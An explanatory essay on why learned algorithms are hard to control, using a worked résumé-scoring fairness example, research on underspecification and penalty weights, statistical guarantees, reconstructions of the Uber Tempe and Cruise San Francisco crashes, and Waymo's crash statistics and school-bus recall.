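# Why the behaviour of learned algorithms is hard to control: self-driving cars, insulin dosing and criminal risk scores

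## What a learned algorithm is and what a guarantee about it would say

A learned algorithm, usually called a model, is a procedure whose behaviour comes from fitting adjustable numbers to data, rather than from rules that people write one by one. Engineers build models to recognise pedestrians in camera images, adjust insulin doses and estimate whether a person leaving prison will offend again. In each case, a bad output can injure people or deprive them of their liberty.

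Philip Thomas, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, said in 2019, "When someone applies a machine learning algorithm, it's hard to control its behavior." The UMass Amherst press release that quoted him, *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, paraphrased him and his co-authors as saying that this risks undesirable outcomes in self-driving vehicles, insulin pumps and criminal sentencing. A model small enough to work out by hand is the easiest place to see what control would mean and what evidence anyone could offer for it.

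### Fitting a line to résumé scores

The paper behind the press release contains one. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, imagine an employer who wants to predict how good applicants will be at a job. The employer has records on 1,000 past applicants: a number for the quality of each résumé and a number for the aptitude that the person later showed, both on a scale from −3 to 3. These records are the data. The employer chooses to predict with a straight line:

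predicted aptitude = a × résumé score + b

The slope a and the intercept b are the adjustable parameters, and each pair of values gives a different line. Training searches for the pair that makes a quantity called the objective function as large or as small as possible. Here the objective function is the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between predicted and actual aptitude, averaged over applicants, and training minimizes it. The resulting line is the trained model. A neural network has the same parts, but with millions of parameters or more instead of two.

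The employer's true objective is a small error over everyone who might ever apply, but nobody can calculate that error. Training instead minimises the error on the 1,000 people in the records, which is an estimate of the error over all possible applicants. A different 1,000 applicants would have produced a slightly different line.

The example is synthetic, so its results can be compared with the truth. Thomas and colleagues assume two equally large groups of applicants. Aptitude averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. A résumé score equals aptitude plus random noise, which also has a standard deviation of 1. Across both groups, the variance of aptitude is 2 and the variance of the scores is 3, so the best possible line for predicting aptitude from score has a slope of 2/3 and an intercept of zero. The slope is below 1 because a high score is partly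 luck, so the best guess of aptitude is closer to the average than the score is.

The average member of group A has an aptitude of 1 and gets a prediction of 0.67, while the average member of group B has an aptitude of −1 and gets −0.67. The line therefore underrates group A by a third of a point on average and overrates group B by the same amount, a gap of 0.67 in all. Thomas and colleagues rule out the usual explanations: the groups are the same size, the records are unbiased, a straight line is the right shape, the model has no access to group membership, and unlimited data would not change the gap. The gap arises because the employer's objective function only minimises squared error, which is a different goal from equalising the two groups' errors.

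Engineers write the rules of conventional control software by hand. A train's braking controller might contain the rule "if the speed exceeds the limit for this section, apply the brakes". An engineer can read that rule, judge whether it is right, and test it just above and just below the limit. Hand-written programs have bugs too, and their rules can interact in unforeseen ways, but each rule describes the behaviour it produces. In Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 1* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield pointed out that aircraft autopilots do not learn, and that the established methods of safety certification assume a system that never changes. His objection applies most directly to systems that keep learning in service. Developers can prevent this by freezing a model's parameters before release, but the parameters still do not describe the model's behaviour as a hand-written rule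 would. The résumé line is about as transparent as a model can be, yet seeing that it underrates group A requires knowing both of its numbers as well as facts about the applicants.

### Where control can fail

Developers can misstate what they want, wrongly infer future behaviour from limited data, or rely on an inference that no longer holds once the model is in use.

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. An employer who wants equal treatment of the groups has to specify that and choose a way to measure it. Equal average errors and equal average predictions are both reasonable measures, but no line in the résumé example achieves both. A similar conflict appears below with COMPAS, a risk score for American courts. The quantity that matters is often hard to measure, so developers fit the model to a proxy, a measurable stand-in, and a model can predict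 the proxy very well but still be wrong about the quantity that matters. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. They criticise other tools, including COMPAS, for treating re-arrest as reoffending, because an arrest is not a conviction and arrest rates often differ between demographic groups. Even a return to prison is unreliable evidence of reoffending, because courts are slow and some people go back for a crime they committed before their first sentence.

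The standard check on inference is a held-out test. Developers set aside part of the data at random, train on the rest, and measure the error on the part they set aside. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain that a good result supports a claim about aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution as the training data. That claim may not hold for a particular group or for data from a different distribution. The résumé line, for example, has an average error of exactly zero because the shortfall in group A cancels the excess in group B.

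The same-distribution condition fails whenever the situations met in use differ from those in the data, which is called distribution shift. Suppose applicants start using a writing tool that adds one point to every résumé score but doesn't change aptitude. The line now overrates everybody by a further 0.67, and no test on last year's applicants could have revealed it. D'Amour and colleagues describe a real case in which a classifier for skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink was a good predictor in the training images, but it would be absent in a clinic where the classifier was supposed to help make that judgement.

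Some delay in the training data for criminal risk scores is unavoidable. RisCanvi predicts whether a person will return to prison for a new offence within five years of release, so the newest complete records describe people who left prison at least five years ago. Singh and Castillo add that the prison service lacks the resources to label outcomes regularly, so the training data is even older.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

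D'Amour and colleagues show that even careful testing may not settle which model to use. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with about the same held-out performance. Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate that depends on the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the duration of illness. Many pairs of values give the same difference and fit the early data identically, yet they predict peaks that are orders of magnitude apart. The pair that training returns depends on where the search started.

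The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers with one procedure, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training. On ordinary test images the classifiers averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The lower average is an effect of distribution shift, while the wider spread shows underspecification, because a classifier's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on the degraded ones. A larger classifier, pre-trained on far more images, also varied much more on some degraded images than on clean ones.

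In a medical version of the experiment, which is closer to deployment, ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting values of their last training stage. Their accuracy varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on images from the four familiar types. Two of the models were compared in detail, and their probabilities were similarly reliable for the familiar types but clearly differed in reliability for the new one. The test set for the new type had only 287 images, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but chance would not easily explain the extra variation in accuracy.

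Models can also disagree about individuals even when the setting stays the same. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) fitted simple models to the COMPAS records published by the news organisation ProPublica. They found a model that was only 1 percent less accurate than the best one but gave the opposite prediction for over 17 percent of people. For 44 percent, the prediction depended on which near-best model was used. When two yes-or-no models disagree about a case, one of them must be wrong, so they cannot disagree on more cases than their combined number of errors. Two models that are each wrong about 30 percent of people can therefore disagree about up to 60 percent.

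In newer work, however, Singh and Castillo found that similarly accurate models they built for the Catalan prisons agreed substantially more than the theoretical worst case. They conclude that having many good models need not make individual predictions severely arbitrary. This is compatible with the result from Marx and colleagues, who searched for the competing model that conflicts most with the best one, while Singh and Castillo measured average agreement within a set of models, on different data. How arbitrary a given person's score is seems to need measuring case by case.

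### Why a penalty for harm does not rule harm out

An obvious remedy is to add a penalty for the harm to the objective function. For the résumé line, training would minimise the squared error plus a weight times the gap between the groups. A weight of zero gives the original line, while a large enough weight closes the gap but makes the predictions worse.

The first difficulty is choosing the weight. If the true distribution is known, a short calculation shows that a weight of 0.85 reduces the gap from 0.67 to 0.1 and raises the mean squared error from 0.67 to 0.91. Thomas and colleagues report a weight of about 4.9 for the same target, which they read off a plot of simulated training runs, but their printed formula does not give that value. Finding either weight requires knowledge of the applicants that no real employer has.

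Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, generalise the complaint, arguing that a weight sets how much extra harm is accepted for a given gain in performance but does not set the level of harm. In their example, a network had to end up with half of its parameters at zero, and finding an acceptable weight took seven full training runs. Lowering a weight can also look like routine tuning, whereas anyone who checks can see that a stated limit has been loosened.

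For some problems, no weight works. Ramirez and colleagues consider minimising cos x, for x between 0 and 90 degrees, while keeping sin x below some limit. If the limit is 0.5, the right answer is 30 degrees. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising cos x + c sin x, where c is the weight. For any weight below 1, the minimum is at 90 degrees, where sin x is twice the limit. For any weight above 1, it jumps to 0 degrees, which respects the limit but makes cos x larger than necessary. At exactly 1 the two ends tie, so no weight gives 30 degrees. Convex (bowl-shaped) problems do not behave this way, but training a neural network is rarely a convex problem.

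Even a well-chosen penalty weight acts only on the sample, so the gap may be zero among the applicants in the records and large among future applicants. Thomas and colleagues found that penalised regression on small data sets often returned lines whose true gap was too large. Training may also stop at a solution that is not the best by its own objective, and that solution can be harmful. In their simulated diabetes experiment, a conventional learner chose rules for insulin doses before meals, with an objective that penalised low blood sugar. It often proposed rules that made low blood sugar more common than the original rule did. The experiment used a metabolic simulator and a baseline that the researchers built themselves, so it is weak evidence about commercial pumps, but it does show that a harm can increase even when it is penalised throughout training.

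Ramirez and colleagues recommend writing the requirement as a fixed limit, which removes the need to guess weights. They concede that a limit met on the training data may fail on new data. Thomas and colleagues propose Seldonian algorithms, which address this problem with a statistical test and are covered in a later section.

### Four kinds of claim

When a developer says that a model is safe, the claim may rest on an average over cases, a bound that holds with high probability, a worst-case proof, or a rate observed in use. These four kinds of support are easy to confuse, and they fail in different ways.

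A held-out test measures average performance. The average doesn't show who is affected by the errors or how bad the worst ones are, and a rare catastrophe barely changes it.

A high-confidence guarantee adds a margin to the measured rate of harm because the test sample may, by chance, understate the true rate. Suppose a finished model causes harm in 10 of 1,000 fresh test cases, a rate of 1 percent. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2m), where m is the number of cases and δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ at 5 percent, the margin is 3.9 points, so the developer can claim a true rate below 4.9 percent. If the measured rate were still 1 percent in 100,000 cases, the developer could claim a true rate below 1.4 percent.

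The 5 percent means that if someone drew a new sample and recomputed the bound many times, at most about one bound in 20 would come out too low. It does not mean that each person is safe with 95 percent probability. Thomas and colleagues make a similar point about guarantees on training itself. There, the probability is over the data sets that training might have received, and any particular model either meets the limit or does not. The bound also assumes that the sampled cases are independent, come from the distribution met in use, and played no part in fitting the model. If that distribution shifts, the bound no longer holds, usually without any warning.

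A worst-case proof involves no probability. For any résumé score between −3 and 3, a line with slope 2/3 and intercept zero gives a prediction between −2 and 2. This bound holds for every applicant with a score in that range, and still holds after any shift that keeps scores within it. The proof doesn't show whether the prediction is right. Proofs apply only to what their premises describe, and the limits they give can be very loose, as with the 60 percent ceiling on disagreement above.

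A rate observed in use comes from real conditions, so nobody has to argue that a test resembled them. But it describes one version of the software in a past period, under particular conditions, and a small number of uses is weak evidence. Even 1,000 independent uses without harm are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a harm rate of 3 in 1,000. Some outcomes are also never observed. An employer who hires by the résumé line, for example, never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done.

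## Two driverless-car crashes reconstructed: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

The résumé line is one model with two parameters, whereas a driverless car runs several far larger models at once, with hand-written code passing the output of one to the next. After a crash, investigators have to find out which piece produced the behaviour. They did this publicly and in unusual detail for two crashes. In March 2018 a test car run by Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the street. Learned components probably made errors in both crashes, but hand-written rules and management decisions account for much of the harm.

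### The chain from sensors to brakes

Both cars' driving systems worked in a chain of separate steps. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with pulses of laser light) scanned the surroundings. Software picked out objects and classified each one, for example as a vehicle or a pedestrian. A tracker linked the sightings of each object over time to calculate its speed and direction, and a predictor estimated where it would go. A planner chose a path and speed that would keep the car clear of the predicted positions, and a controller carried out the plan with the steering, throttle and brakes.

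Developers usually train the classifier on labelled images and laser scans, and many train the predictor on recorded traffic. They have more often written the tracker, planner and controller by hand. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that Cruise used machine learning to predict where pedestrians would go.

Newer end-to-end systems use a single network, or several networks trained jointly, to turn sensor data into a planned path. This removes some of the hand-written steps where code can discard information. It may also leave investigators without labels and tracks like the ones they used in reconstructing the Tempe and San Francisco crashes.

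### Tempe: six seconds on Mill Avenue

The fullest account of the Uber crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. NTSB investigators obtained the car's logs for the report. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system. Uber allowed testing by day or night, but only on mapped routes, at up to 45 mph and outside heavy rain and snow. Engineers call these conditions the system's operational design domain, and the crash happened within them.

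At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018 the car was driving itself north at about 45 mph, the speed limit, with one operator behind the wheel. A 49-year-old woman was crossing the road from left to right, pushing a bicycle. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away.

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past locations and a goal based on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of continuing along that lane. An object classed as "other" got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk also got no goal, although the software might still predict a crossing from their measured velocity if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its past locations and started again.

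The logs show how these rules played out:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
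| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, at a distance of about 350 feet. Her successive positions traced a path across the road, but each time the software gave her a new label, it discarded the earlier positions. When a label lasted long enough for the software to record several positions, it combined them with the goal it assumed for a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the lane next to the car's. The car slowed slightly in the last few seconds only because it was approaching a right turn. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her, treating her as a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds before impact, she had moved further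 into the car's lane and the plan no longer worked.

### The delay before braking

Avoiding her now required harder braking than Uber's limits allowed. Uber defined an emergency as a situation requiring deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g), or deceleration that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent, needless manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

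After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gently, but it would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 40.5 mph. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph.

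Removing the delay would not by itself have prevented the collision. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from her when the emergency began. By a rough calculation, if it had started braking at once, with its deceleration building up only as fast as Uber's limit allowed, it would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. After the crash Uber raised that limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed, which reduces the calculated impact speed to a little over 20 mph. Both figures ignore any lag in the brakes.

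Uber's design relied on the operator to deal with such cases. Phone records show she was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the pedestrian or hit her at a lower speed.

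### San Francisco: from a collision to a dragging

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators after the 2023 crash, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both firms' findings with the California Public Utilities Commission, with parts of Exponent's analysis redacted. Koopman combined the scattered timelines into one.

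At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023 a Cruise car with nobody inside was waiting at a red light, beside a Nissan with a human driver. The lights turned green and both cars pulled away. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane in 2.6 seconds. During that time the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because its learned predictor estimated that she would be out of the car's path by the time it arrived. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

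The Nissan hit the woman at 21.7 mph, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, their predicted paths were already consistent with a collision. Cruise's software compared each path with the Cruise car's planned path, but it did not account for a collision between the Nissan and the woman. The Nissan carried her on its hood and roof before she fell into the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. By then the software was tracking her only intermittently. It still detected that something was in the road, and the car, travelling at 19.1 mph, began braking a quarter of a second before impact. It hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel, and stopped 1.78 seconds after first contact.

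A twentieth of a second later, the car moved off again. It travelled about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath, and stopped 8.8 seconds after the first contact.

Exponent traced this movement to the software's estimate of where she was. At such close range the car's body partly hid her from the lidar, and her tracked position no longer matched her real one. Based on the tracked position, the collision detector registered a side impact. Under Cruise's rules, the car was to make an emergency stop after some collisions, but to stop in the outermost lane after a side impact. The car was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was wrong on its map, so the software kept searching for an acceptable place to stop.

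Pulling over was the car's fallback, which is what a system does when it cannot carry on normally. The industry calls the state a fallback is meant to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the term means only that the vehicle is stable and stopped, and that the risk need not be objectively minimal. Pulling over suits a car with a dented door in a live traffic lane, but here it added to the woman's injuries. Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. It stopped when it did because her body resisted its motion and made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

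### How far the AI was to blame

In the 5.6 seconds before the Tempe crash, the classifier never labelled the woman a pedestrian. That looks like a failure of learning, although the NTSB describes Uber's system mainly by function, so readers must partly infer which parts were learned. In one passage the investigators attribute the failure to the missing crosswalk and a design that did not consider jaywalkers. In another they say that identifying objects is hard for any automated system. If the missing crosswalk did affect her label, even the classification error was partly due to Uber's design.

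The error mattered so much because of rules that people had written. Engineers chose to discard an object's history when its label changed, to leave mid-block crossing out of pedestrians' predicted goals, and to hold back braking. Leaving out mid-block crossing is hard to excuse as an unforeseeable case of distribution shift, because Uber already knew about the hazard. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators routinely met people crossing mid-block, and the company trained them to expect this.

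Simulations suggest how different software would have performed. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross and avoided hitting her. That version changed the prediction rules and probably the classifier too, so the result doesn't show which change mattered most. Volvo simulated its factory-fitted emergency braking. Uber had switched this off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. In Volvo's simulation, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, which makes its system look better, but when the British test organisation Thatcham Research staged the scene on a closed course with a dummy,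 the car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also attributed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators to an inadequate safety culture. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. It filmed the operators but rarely checked the recordings. The investigators cite research showing that people monitor automation badly and are worse at catching failures when these are rare. An operator who watches a fairly reliable car for hours is therefore a weak safeguard, yet Uber's emergency design depended on her. The NTSB also listed the pedestrian's crossing, possibly affected by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing as contributing factors.

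In San Francisco, the car's learned software correctly predicted that the woman would clear its lane. Koopman objects that the planner responded by accelerating towards her while she was in the crosswalk, which left less time to react to a surprise. California's vehicle code requires drivers to slow down or otherwise protect a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The perception software then lost track of her as she tumbled off another car. Such scenes must be very rare in training data, so distribution shift is a plausible explanation, but outsiders cannot check this because of the redactions.

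The car may have been able to avoid hitting her, although Cruise wrote in a blog post that it "unavoidably struck her". Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too, and that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan struck her. Yet Exponent also calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the collision. The Nissan struck her more than two seconds before that point, which is a long time for a computer. The car would have had time to stop if it had treated the first collision as a danger, but it would have needed to react instantly if it had waited until she landed in its lane.

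The AI is an even weaker explanation for the dragging. According to Exponent, the unstable classification made no difference after the impact, because Cruise's rules treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. The wrong position and the faulty map did matter, but a rule that kept the car still after any collision until a person had looked at the video would have prevented the dragging despite both errors. Koopman recommends a brief wait of this kind. He suspects that Cruise favoured quick pullovers because its stranded cars had drawn heavy criticism for blocking traffic. He also notes that Exponent found no hardware or software failure; the design was inadequate for the situation.

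### What became of the programmes

Uber suspended road testing the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor barred its automated cars a week later. Testing resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. According to the NTSB, Uber had by then removed the braking delay, made the software keep an object's history when its label changed, added mid-block crossing as a possible goal for pedestrians, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell the unit to the driverless-vehicle developer Aurora.

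Cruise lost its permit largely because of how it handled the aftermath. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but none of those who briefed California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) mentioned it. They intended to play a video without describing the dragging, and a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing that part. The DMV suspended the permit on 24 October, accusing Cruise of failing to disclose the pullover. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof of intent to deceive. Its lawyers did not interview the regulators, and Smith (2024) points out that GM was also a client and that the firm's report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

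Cruise stopped operating its cars nationwide, recalled 950 of them and updated their software. Its chief executive resigned. According to Fortune (2024), GM replaced nearly all the remaining management and laid off almost a quarter of the staff. In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business and use the technology for driver assistance in privately owned cars.

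## Waymo's robotaxis: a low crash rate and repeated recalls

Neither Uber nor Cruise drove far enough without a human at the wheel to show how often a driverless car does harm. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has driven much further. Its fleet of about 4,000 cars makes more than 500,000 paid trips a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), and the cars have crashed much less often per mile than human drivers. But they have also passed stopped school buses and driven into closed freeway lanes, and both behaviours came back after Waymo released software to stop them.

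### Crashes per million miles

Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers that, by June 2026, covered 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The data on its own crashes come from reports that operators of automated vehicles must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. The rates below are per million miles:

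| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

A crash counts whoever caused it, and an injury counts whether the person was in the Waymo car, in another vehicle or on foot.

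To build the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where the cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Crash rates vary a lot within a city, so they give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They count the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the benchmark group, while a crash involving a Waymo usually involves only one Waymo. They also raise the benchmark rate for crashes causing any injury, because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74 percent, compared with 82 percent with it. The other benchmarks have no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than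 they are.

The figure for serious injuries is based on very few crashes. Waymo had about three over this distance, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. If crashes happen independently, the 95 percent confidence interval for Waymo's long-run average over the same distance is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so the true reduction could be between 85 and 99 percent. For crashes with any injury (about 182 against an expected 1,023), the same calculation gives 79 to 85 percent. These intervals allow for chance in Waymo's count but not for errors in the benchmark. The count of three could also rise, because Waymo leaves a crash's severity as "unknown" when it can't get the police report in time.

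The reduction is much larger for some types of crash than for others. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected.

### The insurers' count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, did its own study of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*, preprint). Waymo adds unreported crashes to the human count when it compares its cars with human drivers. IIHS instead removed minor crashes from the driverless count. To identify these, the researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes from all the companies that filed reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police.

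That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This is a reduction of 68 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 60 to 75 percent). For injury crashes, the reduction is 81 percent (68 to 89 percent). Other drivers caused many of the remaining crashes. The Waymo car was in front in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end collisions. Waymo had only three crashes involving cyclists, too few to show whether its rate differs from that of human drivers. The confidence interval runs from 62 percent fewer such crashes to more than three times as many.

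The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes there at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the rest probably arises because Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area, while Waymo gives most weight to the streets where its cars drive. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, and the rates from Teoh and colleagues imply 76 percent fewer. Their reduction for all police-reportable crashes in the city is only 35 percent. All three comparisons show fewer crashes for Waymo, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

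Both studies rely on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions, and both count injuries in a fleet that often drives empty. Nobody was inside the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed, so there were fewer people to injure. But empty cars can't explain the whole reduction in injuries, because airbag deployments fell by as much, and airbags inflate whether or not a car is occupied.

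Critics cited by Infobae object that the benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so that the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. An insurance study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million miles, found that Waymo's cars had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This is a good answer to the objection about old cars, but the comparison still includes distracted and drunk drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider the average driver a legitimate baseline but add that beating it doesn't make a deployment safe.

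### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Waymo's comparison has no separate rate for deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, but they would have expected only about one at the human rate. If a fleet kills people at a rate of r per mile, and the deaths are independent, the chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−rn). At 95 percent confidence, a record of no deaths rules out any rate that would have made that record less than 5 percent likely, which is any rate for which rn exceeds the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. The upper bound on the death rate is therefore 3/n, the same rule that gives 3 in 1,000 after 1,000 harmless uses.

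Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this rule to driverless cars in 2016. US roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. At the rate of about 1.2 that NHTSA estimated for 2024, the fleet would need 250 million miles, because a higher human death rate is easier to match.

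Waymo's 271.3 million miles would meet the newer requirement if nobody had died. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an article on the Arizona news site Tucson.com, describes a death in September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car hit and killed them. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but statistics for human drivers include such deaths, so a fair comparison has to include this one.

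One death raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. Over 271.3 million miles, the bounds for zero, one and two deaths are 1.1, 1.7 and 2.3 per 100 million miles. So with one death, Waymo would need about 395 million miles to show that it matches the national rate. It added about 50 million miles in its latest quarter, so it could reach that total in 2027 if no one else died.

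The national rate may also be the wrong comparison, because it includes freeways and counts people killed rather than vehicles involved. In the human data that Teoh and colleagues collected, 4,895 drivers were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on ordinary roads in Waymo's cities, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo has driven enough miles to beat that rate with one fatal crash but not with two. Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone.

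A good system would also be unlikely to avoid deaths entirely. A fleet with half the 2024 national death rate would average 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles, and would have only a 22 percent chance of none. Crashes with injuries or airbag deployments are common enough not to have this problem, so the case for Waymo is based on them.

### New software and new roads

The calculation treats every mile as evidence about the same car on the same kind of road. Waymo keeps changing its software, but its crash rates combine all versions. Waymo argues that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse. Both points are fair, but most of the versions included in those rates no longer run on any car.

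A company can't learn from road deaths whether its latest software release is safe before it replaces that release. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, on the site CarComplaints, reports that a fault in how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses affected software from the release of 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November. Waymo was then driving about 2 million miles a week, so the fleet covered about 22 million miles in that period. Even if nobody had died, Waymo could only have concluded that its death rate was below about 14 per 100 million miles, a limit more than ten times the national average.

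Waymo therefore relies on other evidence for each release. It tests every candidate version against acceptance criteria before deployment and compiles a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The long-term crash record gives some indirect support. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 68 percent below that of human drivers, and they note that earlier studies found similar reductions of 64 percent and 55 percent, although the software changed greatly in between. Updates have evidently not made the cars crash more overall, but they can still introduce faults that rarely cause crashes.

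New roads raise the problem of distribution shift. Both comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo began offering robotaxi rides in California only in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The company now serves 15 metropolitan areas, but its published crash rates cover five, none of which gets much snow. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in future locations.

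### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a recall with NHTSA and remedy the defect. Waymo owns all its robotaxis, so its recalls are usually software updates, which it may complete before filing.

Waymo filed recall 25E084 on 10 December 2025, covering more than 3,000 cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or slowed for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or folded its arm. The cars had detected the buses. But Waymo's engineers had designed the system not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses, so a waiting car could treat itself as blocking the bus and move out of the way. Two sensible requirements conflicted, and the software gave priority to the wrong one.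 Waymo's explanation doesn't show whether a learned model or a hand-written rule made that choice, but in either case the system lacked a firm enough instruction to put the stop arm first.

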